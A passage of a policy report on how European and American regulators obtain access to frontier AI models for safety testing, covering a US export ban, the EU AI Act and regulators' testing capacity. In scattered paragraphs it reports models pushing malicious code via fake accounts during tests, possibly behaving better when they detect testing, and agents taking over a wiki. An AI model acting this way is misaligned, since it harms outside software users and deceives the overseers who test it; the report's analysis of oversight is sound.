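Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the government's testers, provide computing power for their tests, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of this continued existing work, but the government still seems to have had more access after the dispute than before it. No law entitled it to test the models.

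Another developer limited a release without being ordered to. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, the company launched its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply when somebody sends a product or a design abroad. A European who uses Fable receives neither, because the model stays on a server.

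Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented for this reason. The Commerce Department said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power today. The regulation Lutnick cited is also about military intelligence in particular countries, whereas his order extended to civilians in countries such as Belgium.

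The department's best argument may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Access could then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court, because the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners exempt finished programs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic, finding the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

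Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the law requires for controls on emerging technologies (letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the kind of letter the department had sent did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

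No court has ruled on this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the ban ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The power therefore remains available, at least as a threat. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary testing framework.

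### What the order meant for Europe

European customers lost access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The Commission could do little more than object.

The restrictions hurt cybersecurity defenders most. CEPA, an American think tank, argued that a measure aimed at attackers had ended up hurting the people trying to stop them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions.

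ENISA had an offer of access but no agreed terms when the order came. It went ahead with an already planned meeting with Anthropic, and the talks shifted towards how the agency could get secure access without causing the company to breach the order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so on its face it left Anthropic free to give ENISA the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the Preview throughout. Nobody has explained publicly why ENISA did not get it in the meantime. Anthropic may have been wary of angering the government, or the two sides may not have finished negotiating.

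The end of the ban did not immediately give ENISA access either. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 abroad, but on 30 June it said it was still coordinating with the US government on expanding access to Glasswing's other partners, including the international ones. This is the best public evidence that the US government had a say in who got access after the ban, though it doesn't show that officials delayed ENISA's access.

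### If an EU request meets an American ban

Suppose Norrmark, the fictional Canadian company, runs its newest model in a data centre in Virginia and sells access to it in Europe. American export rules generally cover technology located in the United States, whoever owns it. The Commission adopts a decision under Article 92 of the AI Act that gives Norrmark 20 working days to provide the Commission's testers with access. A week later the US Commerce Department forbids Norrmark to give any foreign national access without a licence.

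A ban like the one in June would still apply to Commission staff who flew to Virginia, because it covers foreigners on American soil. The Commission could appoint American experts instead, but they would be working for a foreign public body, and the Commerce Department might argue that giving them access meant giving the Commission access. The department might also object if the experts included working exploits in their report to Brussels.

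Norrmark's safest course is to apply for a licence and ask the Commission for more time. If the department refuses the licence, Norrmark has to break one law or the other. It would probably obey the American one, because breaking it could lead to criminal charges, while the Commission can only fine Norrmark or restrict its sales.

It is unclear whether the Commission could fine Norrmark for that choice. The AI Act has no exception for companies whose home or host government forbids them to comply. In the 1988 Wood Pulp case on price fixing, American exporters pointed out that US law permitted their export cartel, but the Court of Justice saw no conflict, because US law did not *require* them to form one. The Court therefore did not have to decide what happens when a foreign government compels a company to break EU law. Even if a fine is lawful, the Commission must keep it proportionate, and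 a company facing conflicting demands from two governments has a good argument for a low one.

The EU also has a "blocking statute", which forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The statute does not cover these export controls. The Commission could try to add them, but that would do little to secure access to models held in American data centres.

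The Commission's leverage depends on whom the ban covers. If it bars all foreigners from using the model, Norrmark has to stop serving Europe anyway, and the Commission has little left to enforce. The harder case is a ban that lets European banks use the model but not the Commission's testers. The Commission could then say that it cannot judge the risk, and ask Norrmark to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU. That would give Norrmark a strong reason to lobby the US government for a licence. But the threat works only if Europe is prepared to lose the model, and by then the banks may be relying on it to find flaws in their software.

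### Who is responsible for security inside the EU

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act therefore leaves the member states' national security powers untouched and excludes AI systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes.

The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. The Act still applies to Mythos if an army uses it, because software companies use it too. A version built only for a spy agency is a harder case, because the exclusion mentions AI systems, meaning finished products, but not the general-purpose models inside them. It's unclear whether the provider of such a model would still have duties under the Act.

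A member state can't avoid EU law just by invoking national security. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the Court of Justice held that EU law applied to a British law that made telecoms companies hand data to the intelligence agencies, because it imposed duties on private companies. A state's own activities are more likely to fall outside EU law if they impose no such duties. By analogy, France's foreign intelligence service could probably test a model under a contract without much interference from EU law. A French law that forced every provider to hand its models to that service would be easier to challenge, though no court has ruled on such a law for AI.

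The Commission therefore can't use its right of access to get a model for a spy agency. It also can't make a national service reveal what it knows about attackers, because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

ENISA's founding regulation also leaves national security to the member states. National agencies such as Germany's BSI have no right under the AI Act to demand a general-purpose model from its provider, so they depend on agreements with companies. Intelligence services depend on such agreements too, unless national law gives them further powers.

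The AI Office has the legal right to test models, but much of the best knowledge of hostile states' methods is held by intelligence services, which lack that right. A service could help the AI Office by designing a realistic test network or by explaining which of a model's abilities would be most useful to an enemy. It may not want to, because a company facing a fine could ask to see the evidence, which might expose how the service gathers intelligence.

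### When a tester would rather keep a flaw secret

Intelligence services also have a conflict of interest. Suppose a service tests Mythos on widely used email software and the model finds a way to read anyone's messages. The service could tell the manufacturer, which would protect everyone who uses the software, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it to read a foreign general's messages.

Secrecy about software flaws has led to serious harm before. The NSA had an attack on Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue, which it reportedly used for years without telling Microsoft. It then lost control of the attack, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England.

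The American and British governments have publicly described how they decide whether to disclose a flaw. Officials weigh its intelligence value against the danger to the public, and both governments say they normally favour disclosure. These procedures are better than leaving the decision to the hackers who want to use the flaw. But the officials deliberate in secret, so outsiders have to trust their account of the results.

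AI probably strengthens the case for disclosure. A service can safely keep a flaw secret only while nobody else finds it. In a 2017 study for RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. That rate is likely to be much higher if many people can run similar models on the same software. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, models from three companies found the same flaws as Fable 5. Those flaws were easy to find, so harder ones may stay secret for longer.

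A service might instead decide to exploit each flaw quickly before someone else finds it. If a model finds hundreds of flaws in a week, officials may also be unable to consider each one carefully.

Because of this conflict, AI companies have reason to prefer civilian testers, and foreign governments have reason to worry about testing by the NSA or GCHQ. Anthropic has promised to take part in an American government clearinghouse for software flaws, set up under the June executive order. The clearinghouse could get flaws fixed faster, but unless its rules prevent it, American intelligence could also learn which European systems are vulnerable before their owners do.

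ENISA doesn't spy, which makes it easier to trust with information about flaws. But it works closely with national agencies, some of which have close links to intelligence services. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours. While the law was being negotiated, security experts warned that this would give governments a valuable list of unfixed flaws. The duty doesn't cover a flaw that only a tester has found, so the unpublished terms of ENISA's access to Mythos 5 should specify who learns of those flaws and when.

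### Trade threats and the AI Act

The US government has also pressured the EU through trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December his trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including the French AI company Mistral.

Those threats were mainly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, not the AI Act. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU addressed the Act more directly in a letter objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the Code that July anyway. The Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule in August 2026, and it sent its first information requests within the month.

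American pressure therefore hasn't stopped enforcement, but it may have made the Commission more careful. The Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, but this is weak evidence that it fears American pressure, because the same would be normal for any new regulator with a small staff. A large fine would be a better test, because it would hurt an American company and give the US government an obvious reason to retaliate.

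The June order applied to the British and the Japanese as much as to the EU, and officials attributed it to the danger of the models, not to any European law. But it showed that the US government can cut off access to a model as well as raise tariffs. A Commission official deciding whether to fine an American company might reasonably consider both risks.

### What Europeans mean by sovereignty

Regnier called the order a "further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty". People use "sovereignty" to refer to several goals, which call for different remedies.

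For a regulator, sovereignty can mean being able to judge a danger without relying on a company's claims. To do this, the AI Office needs skilled testers and access to the model, but Europe does not have to own the model. The European Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity that would do this work from 2027. A foreign ban on access could still interrupt testing, but the EU could keep its test tasks, staff and existing knowledge.

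A hospital that uses Fable to check its software mainly needs the model to stay available. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that these models can transform defence only if access is "reliable and uninterrupted". In June, a right to inspect Fable would not have helped the hospital, and a contract with Anthropic would not have helped much, since the company was obeying its government. Running the model in a European data centre might slow a shutdown, but the June order also covered transfers within and between foreign countries. The hospital would be safer with a second supplier outside the United States or an open-weight model on its own machines, even if those were worse at finding flaws. The Action Plan's contingency measures also address loss of access.

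Others use sovereignty to mean that Europe should build its own frontier models. This would protect European users from an American ban more thoroughly than any contract, provided the chips and data centres were also secure. It would be very expensive, and it would not help the AI Office assess how dangerous Mythos is. Criminals could still use an American or Chinese model to attack a European hospital, even if the hospital itself used a European one.

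If the best European model belonged to a French company, the French government could also invoke national security to restrict access to it. EU rules on free trade between member states would make it harder for France to cut off an Italian hospital than it was for the United States, but those rules have security exceptions, and no court has applied them to an AI model.

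## Can Europe build the capacity to test?

Europe can judge how dangerous an American model is without owning one, but only if it has people who can test it. In the summer of 2026, the AI Office had about 40 people in the unit that does this work, while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 is supposed to help, but the Commission does not appear to have finished any of the plan's four measures on testing and access by early December. Europe has very good hackers but fewer specialists in frontier AI, and EU institutions are slow to hire those specialists.

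### What the Action Plan promises

None of the four measures lets anyone demand a model from a company. That power comes only from the AI Act.

| Measure | Whom it serves | Can it compel a company? | Due | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | The AI Office, and providers that need an outside evaluator | No | 2027 | Not yet operating |
| Criteria for outside evaluators | Evaluators, the providers that hire them, and the AI Office | Not directly | No date | Draft scoring system |
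| Blueprint for structured access | Public bodies, critical infrastructure, security companies, researchers | No | End of 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Secure testing platform | Critical infrastructure and public authorities | No | End of 2026 | Unclear whether it has opened |

The evaluation capacity would be a European alternative to testers such as UK AISI. The European Commission noted in the plan that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and would also cover risks in fields such as biotechnology. The Commission intends to create it through a public call and expects it to be operational in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan doesn't include a budget for it.

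The evaluation capacity will not certify models. The Commission says the capacity will not be a "conformity assessment body", the kind of organisation that EU law requires to check and certify some products before manufacturers can sell them. A provider could include the capacity's report in the Model Report it gives the AI Office, but the AI Office could still decide that the provider had broken the law.

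The bigger weakness is that the capacity may have no models to test. Under the Code of Practice, providers choose their own outside evaluators, and OpenAI may well prefer testers it already knows. The Commission could avoid this problem by appointing the capacity's staff as independent experts for an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. But a tester who had recently worked for OpenAI might not count as independent enough to evaluate its models.

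The criteria for outside evaluators are the furthest along. The AI Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July. In October it published the European Commission's report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would score evaluators on expertise and on independence from the provider's management, money and operations. The AI Office says its views may still change. A final version would not directly bind anyone, but a company that hired a low-scoring evaluator would find it harder to convince the AI Office that its tests were adequate.

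The office is also preparing for evaluators who work inside companies. It plans a workshop in January 2027 on how much access they should have, what they may publish and whether a regulator should grade them, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

The blueprint for structured access deals with the problem ENISA had in the spring, when Anthropic decided who got Mythos and Europeans could not see how it chose. Access can matter a great deal to defenders. American security agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive US government systems within a few hours, Euronews (2026) reported. The blueprint is supposed to set out which European organisations should qualify for such models and what security they need. It should also describe a way for companies to tell the EU early about planned access programmes.

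The blueprint will be guidance and will place no new duties on providers, but a company that followed it might be able to count the arrangement as a safety measure under the Code, which lists staged access as an example. If the blueprint had existed in April, it could not have made Anthropic offer access sooner, but it might have shortened the fourteen weeks between the offer to ENISA and the confirmation of access, because the two sides could have started from standard conditions.

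The blueprint should also include a plan for losing access, whether a provider or a foreign government withdraws it. The Commission published this idea one week after the United States lifted its June order on Anthropic's models, but has not said what the EU would do if it lost access. Keeping a second supplier's model ready would be an obvious start. The Commission will also look at joint procurement, in which European governments would buy access together. A large joint contract might get better terms from Anthropic, but it would not bind the US government.

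The secure testing platform, run by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), would let a power company or ministry try out AI on a simulated network before using it on a real one. Participants would bring their own model accounts and tools and pay their own costs, so a hospital without access to Mythos would not get it through the platform. ENISA would decide who can use the platform and would combine the results. The Commission wants to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none, which should save time.

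### Who are the 36 and the 38?

Two staffing figures circulated when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, and they count different people.

The 36 work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In June, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit. These are probably the same unit. The counts may differ because a few people left, or because one count included vacant posts or temporary staff.

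The 38 posts at the AI Office are new. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies but did not specify their posts. The number matches a request in the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, which the Council of the European Union has published. The Commission estimated that it needed 53 people for new tasks and could move 15 from other work, so it would have to hire 38. It put the cost at about €11.9 million for 2026 and 2027.

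If these are the same 38 staff, most will not test frontier models. Their new tasks concern AI *systems*, which are finished products built on models, such as a chatbot or a tool inside a social network. They would handle complaints, check documents and supervise product trials. Some of this work will help the people who evaluate models, but adding these 38 to the 36 would not double the testing unit.

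Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people in total, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 contract posts to them in 2027. Some of these may be the same posts as the 38. If all 40 are additional, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said they need at least 200. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

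Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many models the office wants to test. The test of Norrmark's model took six people two weeks. If they needed another four weeks to prepare, the total was 36 person-weeks. Suppose 15 companies each released three important models a year, and the office tested all of them for hacking. The 45 tests would take 1,620 person-weeks, or about 37 people working full-time. That would occupy the whole unit and leave nobody to test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

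That is close to a worst case, because a cyber range can be reused and the AI Act makes the companies do most of the testing. The office could therefore choose a few models a year to test. With 36 people it could test those properly, but it would struggle if three companies released surprising models in the same month.

### How Britain compares

The fairest comparison is between the numbers of people who do technical work on advanced models. UK AISI says it has more than 100, nearly three times as many people as the AI Office's entire safety unit. Virkkunen said only that the majority of that unit had technical backgrounds. However, the British figure includes researchers who work on making AI safer and never test a company's model.

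UK AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the AI Office had more than 140 in June 2026. These totals understate the gap in testing capacity, because much of the AI Office works on other things, including support for European AI companies.

Budgets are harder to compare because the Commission does not appear to publish a separate one for testing models. Transformer reported that UK AISI began with £100 million, about two and a half times the €46.5 million the AI Office began with. The AI Office's money had to fund a regulator as well as research. UK AISI says it now gets £66 million a year.

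### Who else in Europe could test?

Several countries have relevant institutions, though none seems to have published tests of frontier models comparable to UK AISI's. In early 2025, France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI. It is not a separate legal entity but links existing bodies, including the national cyber agency ANSSI and the computing research institute Inria. This gives France both hacking and AI expertise without a new bureaucracy, but the people involved also have other jobs. Germany's BSI knows a great deal about cyber defence but could not test Mythos in April.

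Europe's private companies are strong in hacking but have less experience with frontier models. The French company Synacktiv has repeatedly won Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams break into fully updated phones, cars and browsers. People with those skills could design a very demanding test network, but they would still need to learn how to run an AI agent for hours and tell whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool was broken. The Paris start-ups Giskard and PRISM Eval have some experience testing AI models, since they check whether models give harmful or unreliable answers.

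The AI Office has also been seeking out evaluators. The European Commission says more than 70 organisations attended a workshop in December 2024 that led to a network of research institutes, companies and public bodies. The office selected 20 organisations for the July 2026 workshop on evaluator criteria, partly because of their record of high-quality evaluations. Interest in evaluating models seems much more common than experience of it, although the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

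In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. It divided the work into six parts, including one on hacking and one on software for testing agents. If the parts were equal, each would be worth €1.5 million, enough for about one second-level audit at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate. The contractors were also supposed to build test tools, so the money could not pay for regular testing of every major model.

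The AI Office's contractors cannot test a model if the office cannot get access to it. The Next Web reported in July that both the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to obtain some frontier models. Now that Article 92 applies, lack of access is a weaker excuse for not testing.

Members of the Scientific Panel, who serve two-year terms according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), could help with particular evaluations. Five or six of them might agree to spend a month testing a model, but they could hardly do so for every release.

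### What slows Europe down

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found the AI Office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are good by most European standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. The office will never match that, but it doesn't have to, because UK AISI can't match it either and has still hired well. However, Britain pays its testers more than ordinary civil servants, and EU pay scales leave little room to do the same.

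The nationality rules may hurt recruitment more than the salaries do. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to spread jobs among the 27 member states. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, but the AI Office can't hire a leading British or American tester as staff. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. Some have moved the other way, including Friederike Grosse-Holz.

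Hiring also takes too long, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting for an answer. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The office had no scientific adviser for its work on general-purpose models until August 2026, when the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Commission may have had to search a second time.

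Such delays matter because new models come out quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. Awarding a contract to test one particular model could easily take longer than that. A framework contract would avoid much of the delay. The Commission would choose several testers, agree prices and check for conflicts of interest in advance, and then order a test within days.

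Security clearance matters less for an ordinary test, since a confidentiality agreement can protect a company's secrets. It becomes important when an intelligence service is willing to explain how hostile states attack. UK AISI can ask the NCSC for that kind of help, but the AI Office has no comparable agency of its own. For Commission staff who need access to classified information, each person's home country does the background check, so a team of six might depend on six governments.

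Testers need little computing power of their own for a closed-weight model, because the provider runs it on its own servers. Even Norrmark's 60 attempts would have cost only $37,500. Testers have to run open-weight models themselves, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take additional memory.

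Europe has many times that number of chips. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer alone has about 24,000 of a newer type. It is less clear whether a tester could book some of them at short notice for a job that involves attacking computers. The Commission wants to open its AI Factories, computing centres for AI developers, to organisations that use frontier models for cyber defence. It has set no date for this and has not said whether testers working on AI Act evaluations could also use them.

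Secure premises would be difficult to provide only if the AI Office wanted a copy of a closed-weight model. It would then need a building and a network that could keep out foreign intelligence services, and any provider would point out that hackers reportedly attacked the Commission in 2026. The office can run most tests without moving the weights, but it would still need a well-protected place for its test tasks and any working exploits the model produced. The JRC already handles nuclear material at guarded sites, so the Commission has some relevant experience.

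### Build, hire or borrow?

The AI Office could do the testing itself, pay others to do it, or rely on what the British and Americans find.

In-house testers are the easiest to trust with secrets, and they remember what went wrong in earlier tests. They can also defend their methods in court years later. But they are slow to recruit, and the office would need different experts for hacking, biology and loss of control. If it hired enough for the busiest month, some would have little to do in quieter months.

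Contractors can start sooner and can employ people whom the Commission can't. But the best contractors also work for AI companies, which creates conflicts of interest. A regulator with no testers of its own would also have trouble recognizing a poor report. If a contractor wrote that a model had failed 60 attempts to take over a network, someone at the Commission would have to know to ask whether the model's tools had worked.

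British test results are free for the EU to use and are the best available. They could be enough to start a case. If UK AISI reports that a model takes over a hardened network every time, the Scientific Panel can cite this in an alert, and the Commission can then order its own evaluation. Basing a fine on the same report would be much harder, because the provider could demand to see the evidence, and UK AISI might refuse to hand over its secret tasks or might have promised the company not to.

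The EU also can't choose what the British test or when. If it had relied on the Zero Energy results to judge GPT-6 Astra, it would have waited almost three months after the model's release. American results are an even weaker substitute now that CAISI has stopped publishing. The EU has agreements with both countries on exchanging classified information, so the two countries could share secret findings with it, but they aren't required to.

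The most sensible arrangement is probably a fairly small in-house team that designs the tests and checks the results, while contractors under framework agreements do much of the work. British findings would help the team decide which models to look at first. The team would need more than one or two people who can run a serious hacking test themselves, but it would not need a staff of 200. The planned evaluation capacity could be one of the contractors if enough of its income came from sources other than AI companies.

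Europe would also get more from Britain if it had something to offer in return. In October Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office already belongs to an international network for evaluating advanced AI, which UK AISI coordinates. Europe could, for example, contribute human defenders, which Zero Energy lacked. Estonia hosts Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which teams from many countries defend simulated networks against live attacks. If the organisers let a frontier model join the attackers, the AI Office could find out whether human defenders could stop it.

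## Should regulators have a right to test frontier models?

Even a well-staffed AI Office needs models to test, and in Britain and the United States companies can still refuse to provide them. The AI Act already gives the Commission a conditional right to demand access. Whether regulators should have such rights depends on how they would use them. The case for a right to audit is the strongest, because an auditor can check many of a company's claims while a dangerous model stays on the company's servers. A right to test is also justified, mainly for models that are very good at hacking and mainly as a backup when cooperation fails. A right to monitor is the hardest to design, because the records of how people use a model contain a lot of private information.

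### A right to test

Companies judge the risks of their own models and sometimes revise their judgements. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", having become less certain after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was candid in publishing the change, but it made the change only after real incidents, and it alone decided that the higher risk was acceptable.

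METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, but only for its ability to speed up AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of API access to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A regulator could hardly base a decision on a test done under those terms.

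Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get either company's new models. UK AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests at the time, which may have been part of the reason. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the institute had no power to require this.

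The people most exposed to the risk have no say in it. A hospital whose network a model could break into can't opt out of the danger, and it may not be the AI company's customer. Its government is the obvious body to ask questions on its behalf. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that if the EU has to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure, it is "not shaping the ecosystem but queuing for it".

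The strongest objection to a right to test is that each additional tester creates another way for a dangerous model to leak. If ten governments each held a copy of the weights, and each had an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be almost 10%, however careful the company was.

Tests can also harm outsiders without any leak. During UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a real software project. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models only behaved better because they detected the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

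A right to test a model need not include a right to hold a copy of it, since most hacking tests can run while the model stays on the company's servers. This greatly reduces the risk that the model is stolen, but not the risk that an agent escapes from the tester's network. Regulators should therefore have to contain their tests at least as well as they expect companies to contain theirs.

Another objection is that an unskilled regulator would learn little. According to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen acknowledged in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to assess, and that proper testing took highly qualified specialists, experience and time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a similar point from Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at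 Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access. A bad test that misses a model's dangers may be worse than no test, because the company can cite the clean result.

This is a good reason to test only a few models a year but a weak one for denying the regulator access, because good testers are unlikely to join an office that has no models to test.

### A right to monitor

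A test in September can't show what criminals are doing with the model in December, but the company may be able to see it in its records. Britain's NCSC found that some recent attackers had used illegally resold access to closed models, so those companies' logs probably contained traces of the attacks. A regulator that could see a sudden rise in blocked hacking requests might warn hospitals and banks before the attackers reached them.

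Companies also decide what to report. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki its agents had taken over, but not about the RubyGems intrusion. A regulator that could inspect the logs of a company's own agents would depend less on those decisions.

The best argument against such a right is privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies paste in secret source code. A regulator with a live feed of those conversations would hold one of the most sensitive collections of data in Europe. Police forces and intelligence services would soon ask to use it, and foreign hackers would try to steal it.

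For most purposes, a regulator could do without customers' conversations and ask instead how many accounts the company had closed for hacking, how many requests its filters had blocked, and how often customers had successfully appealed. If those figures suggested a serious problem, it could ask for a limited sample of conversations with the names removed. The case for opening the logs of agents in the company's own tests is much stronger, because they contain far less personal data and the July intrusions would have shown up in them.

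Outside evaluators could instead work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed permanent teams of them to check that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He promised that Anthropic would host such a team and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. By October, METR had six employees at Anthropic's offices, with company equipment. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

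Amodei pointed out that banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. That precedent is mixed, because supervision helps only if someone has the power and the will to act on what the supervisors find. American supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

### A right to audit

In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing a company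 had used and how its models had scored in evaluations.

An auditor can check a company's claim about how much computing it used to train a model against the data centre's records. Suppose a company says it used 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10^25. The records show that 20,000 chips worked on the model for 60 days, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, five times what the company declared. To check an evaluation, the auditor could repeat a random sample of the tasks and confirm that the company had tested the same version of the model it later sold.

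A company that has told the truth loses little from such checks beyond some staff time. The auditor can do much of the work on the company's premises, so fewer people outside the company have to handle a dangerous model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a voluntary audit of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, and METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Still, outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. A regulator with a legal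 right to audit could read the evidence itself and keep it secret.

The most serious objection is Martino Lena's argument against outside testing, that companies set many of the standards themselves. An audit might then confirm only that a company had followed its own weak rules.

But this is also a reason to set minimum standards rather than leave the claims unchecked. The regulator could specify, for example, how companies should count refusals and how much computing power they should allow in a hacking test.

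### Would compulsion backfire?

AI companies have given much of the deepest access so far voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, showed UK AISI how their classifiers had scored individual messages. A company under legal orders might have withheld those scores and supplied only a few documents through a lawyer. Compelling access could therefore give a regulator worse information than voluntary cooperation does, even though its legal right would be stronger.

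Events in 2026 only partly support this worry. OpenAI offered its model to the AI Office in May, less than three months before the office's enforcement powers were due to begin. In September, Anthropic left out UK AISI, which had no such powers. Two cases can't settle the question, but goodwill was evidently not a dependable substitute for a right to test. A regulator with formal powers can still ask for access before using them, as the AI Office does.

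Companies might hold models back from Europe, as they have done with other products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months later than in Britain and the United States, because of questions from the Irish data protection authority. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features for European iPhones, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld image-processing Llama models from the EU the same year.

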